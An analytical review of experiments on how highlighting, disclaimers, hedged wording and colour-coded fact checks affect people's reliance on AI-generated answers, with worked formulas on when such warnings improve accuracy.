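A reader who expects 80% of statements to be true and 75% of the errors to be marked should put the chance that an unmarked statement is true at 94%. If the marks catch only 25% of the errors, the chance is 84%. The reader is right to trust unmarked text a little more than the text as a whole, but overestimates the difference.

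In their first experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 people to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 of them false. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These effects are small, perhaps because many people overlooked the warning.

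The second experiment used a much more noticeable warning, a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture. The 1,568 participants said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing on social media. Some saw the stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and others saw both those stamps and a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
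|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

False headlines without a stamp became more popular when other false headlines had a "FALSE" stamp, but not when true headlines had stamps too. With only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% of people believed that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% when true headlines also had stamps.

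Participants had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. When the only stamps were "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with 16 of 32 overall. The researchers had also told everyone that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Readers of AI text rarely have such information, so they have to guess how many of the errors a display marks.

These results also suggest roughly what share of errors a display must mark to do more good than harm. If the warning lowers belief in a marked falsehood by w and raises belief in an unmarked one by i, the two effects cancel when the share of falsehoods marked is i/(w + i). That share is 21% for the accuracy ratings and 32% for sharing. A display that marks only text below a confidence threshold could easily mark a smaller share than either when the model makes most of its errors with high confidence.

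The effect may not appear everywhere. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes the evidence on warnings attached to single items as conflicting, and cites a comparison in which specific corrections of false headlines had no adverse effects. However, *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar pattern, in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. Those labels identified how the images were made and did not indicate whether a claim was true.

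#### Evidence from AI text

For AI text, the evidence comes mostly from interviews and comments. One participant in Mei and colleagues' study said that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. But a third checked those parts more closely, in case the tool had missed something. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), a study of translation errors, highlights helped people find critical mistakes such as a wrong negation, but some worried that they would overlook errors elsewhere.

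Readers can miss an error in unmarked text by skipping the text or by believing it more because it is unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty passage by passage, warns that readers may think someone has checked the unhighlighted part of an answer. The risk is greatest for false claims that a model repeats every time, because methods based on agreement between answers miss them.

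This explanation partly fits the medical experiment. Word shading was the only one of the three displays that left some text unmarked, and the only one that raised agreement. One participant wanted to double-check when an answer had many red words, which suggests that a mostly unmarked answer gave less reason to check. But if people had taken unmarked words as approved, they should also have been more confident in the AI's answers and checked them less, and neither change was significant. A more direct test would compare agreement on answers with many red words and answers with few.

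Marking the true headlines as well solved the problem for headlines. The green in the car-search tool did something similar but had no clear benefit. Shading every phrase would go further, leaving no text unmarked.

### Detail that looks like honesty

Word shading might also raise agreement by making an AI system seem open about its weaknesses. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the related idea that people accept an answer more readily when they can see reasoning behind it. They gave groups of 25 high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Most participants couldn't solve the problems, so they had to judge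 the answers largely by what they were shown.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it may have contained useful clues. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, but much more for right answers. People did best on wrong answers when shown arguments for and against, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, and a difference of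 seven points could easily be chance.

People rated the AI's full reasoning as less helpful for understanding how it reached its answer than an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards. When they did find the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only about half were right.

However, visible detail doesn't explain the medical result well. The step diagram showed more detail than word shading, including arguments for and against the answer, but didn't raise agreement. The displays also made no significant difference to how competent people found the system or how well they thought they understood its answers. If word shading had made the AI seem more honest, these ratings would probably have risen.

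### How good the scores were

Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that accuracy didn't improve partly because the scores were overconfident. That explanation doesn't fit the whole-answer bar very well. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Someone who rejected every answer above 50% and accepted the rest would have been right on five of these seven questions, or 71%. People who saw the bar were right only 62% of the time across all eight questions, so many of them evidently didn't follow it.

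Participants may not have known how to use the uncertainty scores. Taken literally, an uncertainty of 87% on a yes-or-no question means the opposite answer is probably right, but a reader could also take it as general advice to be careful. Some participants complained that they didn't understand where the scores came from. One started checking thoroughly at around 50% uncertainty, which is sensible, but someone who checks can still miss the error.

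Poor scores are a more plausible explanation in the case of word shading, because token probabilities are badly suited to yes-or-no questions. When asked whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella, the AI replied that it "is a common side effect". The side effect is real, but the word "common" is wrong. The model was repeating the question's wording, so it probably gave "common" a high probability and the display left the word unshaded. The red would then have fallen on less predictable words in the explanation, and a reader could have checked those without finding the error.

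### Three things that changed at once

The differences between the groups may not be due to granularity at all, because the displays also differed in the source of their scores and in their visual form. The word display used token probabilities and a red background. The step display used the model's own statements of confidence, adjusted by a further calculation, and a diagram. The whole-answer display used a stated confidence and a bar. If token probabilities were a worse guide to errors than the other scores, word shading could do badly even if shading single words is a good idea. The diagram might have reduced checking because people found it satisfying to explore, whatever scores it contained.

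Villavicencio and colleagues set up the study this way because, they argue, each level of detail has its own usual methods, and forcing one method on all three would have produced unrealistic displays. They also reviewed the scores by hand to remove obvious conflicts between the displays. The comparison is useful to a company choosing between three existing designs, but it can't show which part of a design was responsible for any difference in results.

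A follow-up study could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. For example, researchers could average the token probabilities into a single bar, or ask the model for its confidence in each phrase and shade the phrase accordingly. They would also need more questions, because with only four wrong answers, one unusually convincing mistake can noticeably change how often people appear to accept errors.

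## Highlighting compared with disclaimers and hedged wording

Two simpler remedies use words instead of colour. A product can show a permanent disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", or the model can begin a doubtful answer with "I'm not sure, but". In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared highlighting with a disclaimer in an experiment with 400 people, and the disclaimer did slightly better.

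Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated from photos how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. They answered each question first on their own and again after reading advice from GPT-4o, with a small bonus for accuracy each time. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for every question and chose between them at random.

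About 100 people saw the plain advice. A second group saw a disclaimer after it, which began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw tokens with a probability below 37% in red and those between 37% and 61% in pink. The last group saw advice that only implied the answer. On the logic questions it gave reasons for an option without naming it, and on the jar questions it left out the final calculation.

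The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. Advice counts as bad if following it brought them no closer to the true number. The ratio compares how often people followed good advice with how often they followed bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart.

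| Result | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlights | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed bad advice (overreliance) | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Logic: ignored good advice (underreliance) | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Logic: ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars: followed bad advice (overreliance) | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |
| Jars: ignored good advice (underreliance) | 20% | 26% | 20% | 55% |
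| Jars: ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |

On the logic questions, highlights and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to ignore more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved both rates, and only its ratio was significantly better than that of plain advice. This is weak evidence because one significant result in twelve could easily be chance, and Bo and colleagues tested the ratio twelve times, since they used three definitions of following advice on the jars. Final answers were no more accurate with any of the three than with plain advice.

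The jar results depend on what counts as following the advice. If only almost complete adoption counts, the disclaimer reduced overreliance from 32% to 21%, while highlights raised underreliance from 53% to 70%. People who saw highlights still moved towards good advice but stopped short of it.

Highlighting also had poor results for confidence. Participants rated their confidence before and after the advice, and on the logic questions it rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. This was true across all groups combined, but highlighting was the only individual condition in which the difference was significant. With the disclaimer, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was bad. In the jar task, confidence rose more after right decisions only when the answer was implied. People who saw highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and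 less helpful than people who saw it without them.

Similar colours worked much better in the car-search tool, probably because its users could respond to a red number by asking again. Bo and colleagues showed fixed advice and asked participants not to consult other sources, so participants who were worried by a red word had nothing to check it against. The highlights may also have marked choices of wording rather than errors, especially since the researchers had deliberately produced the bad advice.

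### What a warning costs when the AI is usually right

Half the advice in this experiment was bad, which makes any warning look more useful than it would be with a better assistant. Let a be the share of answers that are right, R the share of right answers people accept and W the share of wrong answers they accept. Suppose people always correct a wrong answer they reject, and always end up wrong when they reject a right one. Then

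share correct = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

If an assistant is right 80% of the time and people accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, they are correct in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of cases. Suppose a warning lowers acceptance to 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. People are then correct in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 78% of cases. They make more mistakes even though overreliance has fallen by 20 percentage points and underreliance has risen by only 10.

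The warning fails because there are four right answers for every wrong one. When a warning lowers both rates of acceptance, it improves accuracy only if

(fall in W) / (fall in R) > a / (1 − a)

Here the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the right side is 19, so a warning that makes people reject one more right answer in 100 helps only if it also makes them reject at least 19 more wrong ones in 100. By this rule, the highlights in the logic task would help only if the assistant were right less than about 56% of the time, and the limit for the implied answer is about 70%.

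Accuracy isn't always the right goal, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Per 100 answers, the warning in the example stops readers from accepting four wrong answers but leads them to reject eight right ones. It is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose.

The result also depends on what people do after rejecting an answer. If half of those who reject a right answer return to it after checking, the share correct is 86% both with and without the warning. A warning therefore reduces accuracy less when checking is easy.

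### The same warning on every answer

A standing disclaimer doesn't identify which answers are doubtful, so at most it can make readers more careful with all of them. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found no sign of this effect among 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, each deliberately ambiguous between two conditions. They then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen. They changed their minds in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one.

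The students followed so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have reduced their reliance on it. The margin of error is also wide enough that the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Since both diagnoses were plausible, the experiment can't show whether the warning helped anyone reject a mistake.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with more detailed, structured information about the risks of language models, in an experiment on health questions with 500 people. The structured information lowered trust, especially when it dealt specifically with health, but people felt no more confident in deciding when to rely on the model.

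Repetition may weaken a disclaimer further. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people who see the same warning on every answer come to treat it as background text, and that some may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty. Bo and colleagues doubt that their disclaimer would keep working in long-term use, since each participant saw it only four times.

Models now rarely add such warnings to their medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) examined output from models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that the share of language-model answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% to just under 1%.

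*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* surveys such experiments and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. It rates descriptions of where a system tends to fail as more promising, because they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. For example, a car-search tool could warn that it often gives cargo space with the seats up. Such a warning needs no token probabilities, but somebody has to know the typical errors in advance.

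### "I'm not sure, but…"

Hedged wording can apply to a single answer, as a colour can. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested it on 404 people with eight yes-or-no medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of them were wrong. One group saw no hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person in one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal in the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The software chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right. A fourth group saw no AI answers, so its first three figures in the table show how often people's own answers happened to match the AI's.

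| Result | No hedges | First person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |
| Accepted right answers | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Gave the correct final answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

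First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers did best, but only because the AI was so often wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means giving the right one, so the formula applies exactly. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, about 77% of final answers would have been correct without hedges, 82% with first-person hedges and 75% with no AI.

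Word shading had no such benefit in the very similar medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. A hedge at the start of an answer applies to the "yes" or "no" that follows, while red words in the explanation may be unrelated to the mistake. The participants and questions differed, so the comparison is loose.

The first-person hedge seems to have made people more careful even with answers that had no hedge. In that group, people accepted 56% of the unhedged wrong answers and 48% of the hedged ones, compared with 67% and 52% in the impersonal group. The impersonal hedge made more difference to the answers it was attached to, but people treated the unhedged wrong answers as people who never saw a hedge did. Unstamped headlines had looked approved, but there is little sign here that unhedged answers did. People in the first-person group were more likely to put the uncertainty down to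 the AI's own limits (21%, compared with 7%), which may be why they were also more careful with unhedged answers. They were also less willing to use the system again.

Both hedges also made people reject some right answers. Acceptance of right answers was about 4 points lower with a first-person hedge than without one in the same group, and 12 points lower with an impersonal hedge. A hedge that appeared mainly on wrong answers would lead people to reject far fewer right ones.

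The exact wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In a trivia experiment, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer instead of looking it up. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". They also relied on 68% of those with "I would answer it's", which states no confidence. Every reported figure is a multiple of 4%, so each phrase probably had only about 25 judgments, and small differences between phrases mean little.

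### Wording that follows the model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used hedges that did carry information. Its 301 participants read AI answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates were little better than guesses at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities, separated them better (AUC of 0.75 to 0.78).

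The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. To simulate a system that matches its wording to its confidence, they kept only the estimates people had made when the wording happened to match the model's confidence. These estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases.

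Participants did not make better decisions, however. In the multiple-choice part, where they also gave their own answers, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to correct it.

The formula assumes that people correct every wrong answer they reject. If they correct only a third of those answers, the warning in the earlier example lowers accuracy from about 75% to 69%, a loss of almost 7 points instead of 4. If people can't answer the question themselves, the warning needs to come with a way to find the correct answer.

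Asking a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors into its explanation. In one example, the model correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after a collision. In the unsure version, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions, although according to the question they had stuck together. A coloured background would have shown doubt without adding a false reason for it. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the opening words.

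#### Longer answers

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and its shortest about 9. The shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

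Length can make an answer look reliable, much as polish does, and it may weaken the effect of a hedge in the same answer. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training encourages long, assertive explanations because developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer detail. Shortening the explanation is an easy remedy, but a reader who wants to check the reasoning may need the longer version.

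Colours have a clear advantage over words in a long answer because they can mark a single date as uncertain without adding text. Ten hedges in a paragraph would make it longer and harder to read. But a hedge remains when someone copies the text into an email or has it read aloud. None of these experiments showed people the same confidence values once as colours and once as words, so we don't know which works better when the estimates are equally good.

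### Writing a reason before accepting

Another approach gives people no new information but makes them work before they accept an answer. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, September 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight improvements. Four were sound, and the researchers had deliberately built a flaw into each of the others, such as an invented theory with false references or an irrelevant data source.

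In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Those who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who only clicked. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% among those who only clicked, a difference that chance could easily explain. Requiring reasons therefore reduced overreliance without measurably increasing underreliance. Neither the highlights nor the implied answers had this effect on the logic questions.

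All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but 31% of those who decided on each suggestion with just a click still accepted all eight. In a third group, students could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did, so having to decide on each suggestion separately made almost no difference. Among students who had to give reasons, 16% accepted everything, although the difference from the clicking group was just short of statistical significance.

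The implied answers in the experiment by Bo and colleagues also took effort to use, but they led people to ignore a lot of good advice about the jars. The difference may be that people had to finish the calculation themselves to use an implied answer, while keeping their own estimate took no work. Tao and colleagues required a reason for rejecting a suggestion as well as for accepting one, so neither choice was easier.

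Many of the students' reasons were shallow. They justified flawed suggestions with remarks such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding", and some pasted the same sentence several times. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false, while 24 objected that it contradicted or was irrelevant to their argument. Those 24 would presumably have accepted an invention that supported their case.

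Tao and colleagues can't separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending more time. Being asked for a reason may also suggest that something is wrong, but general suspicion would probably have reduced acceptance of sound suggestions too, and it didn't fall. The researchers didn't grade the revised proposals, so their study doesn't show whether the final texts were better.

The extra time would be hard to justify with a more reliable assistant. Excluding students who accepted everything, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. With half the suggestions flawed, students spent roughly three extra minutes for each flawed suggestion they avoided accepting. If only one suggestion in twenty were flawed and students behaved the same way, they would spend about half an hour.

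## Colours that show whether a statement checks out

Asking for a written reason leaves all the checking to the reader. Software can do some of that checking by comparing each statement with a source and colouring the text by how well the two agree. The colour then shows a factuality score instead of a token probability. Readers can easily mistake a match with the source for proof that the statement is true.

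### Every phrase or only the doubtful ones

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees, that compared several ways of showing such scores. In the first, participants saw a question about Beyoncé's films, an answer, and a text adapted from her Wikipedia article, which the researchers asked them to treat as accurate. The researchers had written the answer and made about half of it wrong. In the second, 49 people saw a medical question and 55 saw a human-resources question. A language model wrote the answers, and the researchers inserted errors into them.

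Participants first rated the plain answer, then six versions of it marked in colours from red (a score of 0) to green (a score of 1). One design coloured all the text, another coloured only the low-scoring parts (below 0.5 in the first experiment), and a third used coloured underlines and printed the score as a number. Each design had one version that scored whole phrases and one that scored single terms. If an answer dated the film *Dreamgirls* to 2008 instead of 2006, the term version would mark only "2008", while the phrase version would also mark the rest of the phrase.

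The table gives average ratings out of 7 for trust in the AI and for ease of checking the answer. The last column is the average rank among all seven versions, where 1 is best.

| Display | Trust (first) | Trust (second) | Ease (first) | Ease (second) | Rank (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 | 5.14 |
| All phrases coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 | 2.56 |
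| Low-scoring phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 | 3.62 |
| Phrases with numbers | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 | 3.56 |
| All terms coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 | 3.94 |
| Low-scoring terms coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 | 4.02 |
| Terms with numbers | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 | 5.16 |

Participants liked full phrase colouring best, and in the second experiment they ranked it significantly above every other version. In both experiments, they trusted the AI more with this colouring than with plain text. The colouring may have made the answer easier to check, but the improvement was significant only in the first experiment. Everyone had also read the same answer at least once before the colours appeared, which may have made checking feel easier.

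Colouring every phrase had higher average ratings for trust and ease than colouring only the low-scoring ones, but the differences weren't significant when the researchers compared the two designs directly. People may like to see that the software has checked everything. Colouring every phrase also leaves no unmarked text that readers could assume is approved, although Do and colleagues didn't test whether this mattered.

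Marking single terms worked well in the first experiment and badly in the second. The Beyoncé answer had 10 marked terms, while the medical answer had 17 and the human-resources answer had 39. Do and colleagues suspect so many marks overwhelmed people. Numbers on single terms were the worst combination, and in the second experiment people found that version much harder to check than plain text.

#### Approval and errors

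Nobody had to accept or reject anything, so these ratings don't show that people accepted fewer errors. Trust rose even though about half of the Beyoncé answer was wrong, but even the highest average trust rating, 3.67, was below the middle of the scale.

The rise in trust may have been reasonable, since a system that marks nearly all of its mistakes deserves more trust than one that marks none. The colours in these experiments did mark nearly all of them, because the researchers knew where the errors were. They assigned the scores by hand in the first experiment. In the second, software compared each phrase with the correct original answer, which a real product wouldn't have. If a real product missed a third of the errors and coloured them green, the same increase in trust could lead people to accept more errors.

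Do and colleagues suggest that the colours brought trust closer to the right level. People who had thought the plain answer accurate lost trust when they saw the colours, and people who had thought it inaccurate gained some. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the plain answer accurate. Part of this pattern would probably appear even if the colours had no effect, because people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time.

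Ratings and decisions can also move in opposite directions, as they seemed to with the car-search tool. To find out whether full phrase colouring reduces overreliance, researchers would have to show some errors in green, show the source only after a click, and let people accept or reject each statement.

### Google's green, orange and unmarked text

Do and colleagues gave their participants a reliable source on the same screen, whereas Google's chatbot Gemini had to find sources itself. When users clicked "Double-check response" under an answer, the software searched the web for content related to the answer's statements. Microsoft's example for designers, *Google Gemini*, lists the progress messages that users saw, from "Searching on Google" to "Check completed", and mentions a pop-up that explained the colours.

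The second column below follows Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a help page, as it stood in October 2024.

| Mark | What the search had found | How a reader could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Content that was likely similar | Believing a false claim because a web page repeats it |
| Orange | Content that was likely different, or nothing relevant | Rejecting a true claim that few web pages mention |
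| None | Too little information to judge, or the text wasn't a factual claim | Taking an unchecked claim as approved |

Green showed that a statement agreed with a web page, but the page could be wrong. For example, an answer with the outdated height of Mount Bartle Frere could have turned green because some government websites still give it. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* warned of this problem, and also that a page shown as similar might contradict Gemini. That could happen with an article that repeats a myth to refute it. Green statements came with a link, but Gemini had not necessarily used the linked page to write its answer, so a reader could be wrong to cite it as Gemini's source.

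Google sometimes described the feature less cautiously. Google (2024) told business customers that the feature highlighted statements "corroborated or contradicted on the web", and Google's safety website listed it under the heading "Built-in fact checking". A reader who had seen only that heading would have good reason to think green meant a statement had been confirmed as true.

Orange combined two very different results. Suppose an answer contains 100 factual statements, 90 of them true, and the search turns out as follows.

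| Result of the search | True statements | False statements | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar content (green) | 72 | 3 | 4% |
| Different content (orange) | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| No relevant content (orange) | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Too little information (unmarked) | 9 | 1 | 10% |

In this invented example, 6 of the 15 orange statements (40%) are false. That figure combines statements that a web page contradicts, which are probably wrong, with statements that the search couldn't find, which are probably right. Readers could click on an orange statement to learn more, but they couldn't tell the two kinds apart at a glance. Someone who distrusted all orange text would reject nine true statements along with the six false ones.

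Unmarked text was also ambiguous, since it could be an opinion, a greeting or a factual claim that the software couldn't evaluate. The check skipped code and tables too, so a table of dates or prices stayed unmarked even though a search could have checked them. Users who knew only that Gemini had completed its check might have assumed that the table had passed.

The colours also appeared only when the reader clicked to see them. This kept ordinary answers uncluttered, but a reader who suspected nothing had no reason to click and so would not have seen the orange.

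Google appears to have withdrawn the feature in mid-2026. Its index of Gemini help pages listed the feature in November 2025, and its New Zealand index still did in May 2026. By August, Google's index listed only a page on related sources, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. That page describes a button that opens a panel of links, with no double-check or colours. Readers now have to compare the answer with the links themselves.

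### Coloured quotes in climate scripts

Software has an easier task when it only has to check whether a quotation appears in a document. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* describes a writing assistant that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built to answer questions from 162 research documents on climate storytelling and quote passages from them. They tested it on 26 creative professionals from film, television, journalism, games and theatre, most of whom had more than eight years of experience.

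Each participant worked on climate scripts with two versions of the assistant, spending 20 minutes with each. One brief was for a detective thriller set during a record heatwave in Europe. Both versions had numbered badges that linked to the source documents. The second also underlined quotes in colour, and clicking an underline opened the document at the quoted passage.

The colour depended on how closely the quote matched the document. A word-for-word match scored 1, a match with paraphrases or gaps scored between 0.4 and 1, and a match of only scattered keywords scored below 0.4. The underline was green for scores of at least 0.8, yellow for scores from 0.4 to 0.8, and red for lower scores.

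| Average per person | Badges only | Badges and colours |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers over badges or underlines | 3.46 | 21.35 |
| Source documents opened | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| Source views under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 |
| Source views of 30 seconds or more | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 |
| Ease of verification (out of 7) | 5.19 | 5.38 |
| Information overload (out of 7) | 2.15 | 2.88 |

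Only the increases in hovers, short source views and trust were statistically significant. Xu and colleagues are probably too generous in calling the sixfold rise in hovers a substantial increase in verification. Of the 555 hovers in the coloured version, 525 were over underlines, and the quotes in the other version didn't respond to the pointer. Hovers over the badges, which both versions had, fell from about 90 in total to 30. A pointer can also cross a long underlined quote by accident.

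Where people hovered is better evidence. Among the 18 participants who hovered over both doubtful and well-matched quotes, each doubtful quote got 3.24 hovers on average, compared with 0.86 for each well-matched quote. The colours seem to have drawn attention to the doubtful quotes. They may also have led people to look briefly at the sources, since 17 participants opened at least one document when the colours were shown, compared with 11 when they weren't.

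The assistant produced 1,340 quotes, of which 84 were yellow or red. Xu and colleagues checked those 84 by hand and found that 79 were faulty. The model had invented 37 of them, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased 6. The warnings were therefore right 94% of the time. Few detectors of factual errors come close to this, but the software had a much narrower task.

A green underline showed that the words were in the document, but the document could be outdated or wrong. One participant called some answers about hydrogen misleading and incorrect, and another noticed old sources. A sentence could also have misrepresented the green quote cited to support it. Xu and colleagues didn't review the green quotes or measure whether participants caught the faulty ones, so the study can't show that the finished scripts contained fewer errors.

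The coloured version also added clickable quotes and a three-dimensional map of the documents. Only six people clicked on the map, so it probably made little difference. But the clickable quotes may account for some of the extra source views, because they took people directly to the right passage.

### Where readers find doubt in a long answer

Unlike a quote, a doubt about ordinary text often has no clear beginning or end. Before building the U-Lens tool, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people who used language models daily to each read three long AI answers (a biography, an account of a historical event and a scientific explanation) and highlight whatever they doubted.

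Participants sometimes doubted a single date or term, sometimes a whole sentence, and sometimes an entire passage because they knew too little about the subject. They also doubted connections between facts. One participant wondered whether a man had really been both of Italian ancestry and raised in San Francisco, and asked how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected in 1968".

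Factuality scores for single phrases can't show whether the facts are connected correctly. The second example was probably about the Crab Nebula. If so, both dates could be right, because astronomers saw the supernova in 1054 and found the pulsar it left behind in 1968. Software that checked the dates separately would colour both green, but the reader still wouldn't know how they fit together. It would be worse if an answer mixed up two real people, because each detail could match a web page and turn green even though the combination was false.

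Participants also had trouble deciding how much text to highlight, which helps explain why Do and colleagues found no highlight length that worked best in both experiments. Phrases were the more popular choice, and a phrase is often long enough to contain a claim but short enough to check.

Participants in Mei and colleagues' study were suspicious of exact dates, names and numbers, and also of vague wording and densely packed detail. Depending on the doubt, they wanted to look up a date, ask the model to explain a vague statement, or discard a doubtful passage altogether. A colour alone doesn't show which of these would help.

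Readers can also fail to suspect errors. In the later test with 18 people, 13 said that U-Lens pointed out details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. Both displays in that test used the same basic estimates, which came from a small statistical model. Mei and colleagues had trained it on 7,059 pieces of AI text that another AI system had checked by searching the web. The model used token probabilities and similar signals to estimate whether new text was likely to be supported, without another search.

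People wasted far fewer checks with U-Lens than with plain sentence labels, so the way a tool presents an estimate can matter as well as the estimate's quality. The sentence labels marked too many sentences, and people still had to work out which part was in doubt. One participant asked, "what exactly are you questioning?" U-Lens explained each marked point, but it used a language model to write the explanations and look for doubtful connections, so the improvement can't be attributed to the finer marks alone. Six of the 18 participants worried that jumping between marked points would fragment their reading.

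### Colours that people can read

Red and green are familiar from traffic lights, and one of the climate writers was "slightly obsessed" with the scheme. But about one man in twelve of northern European descent has some difficulty telling red from green, and the same people can find Google's orange and green hard to distinguish. Do and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and recommend different colours for the ends of the scale, or added shading, for wider use. None of the climate writers reported a colour-vision deficiency, so their enthusiasm is little evidence of how readers with one would manage.

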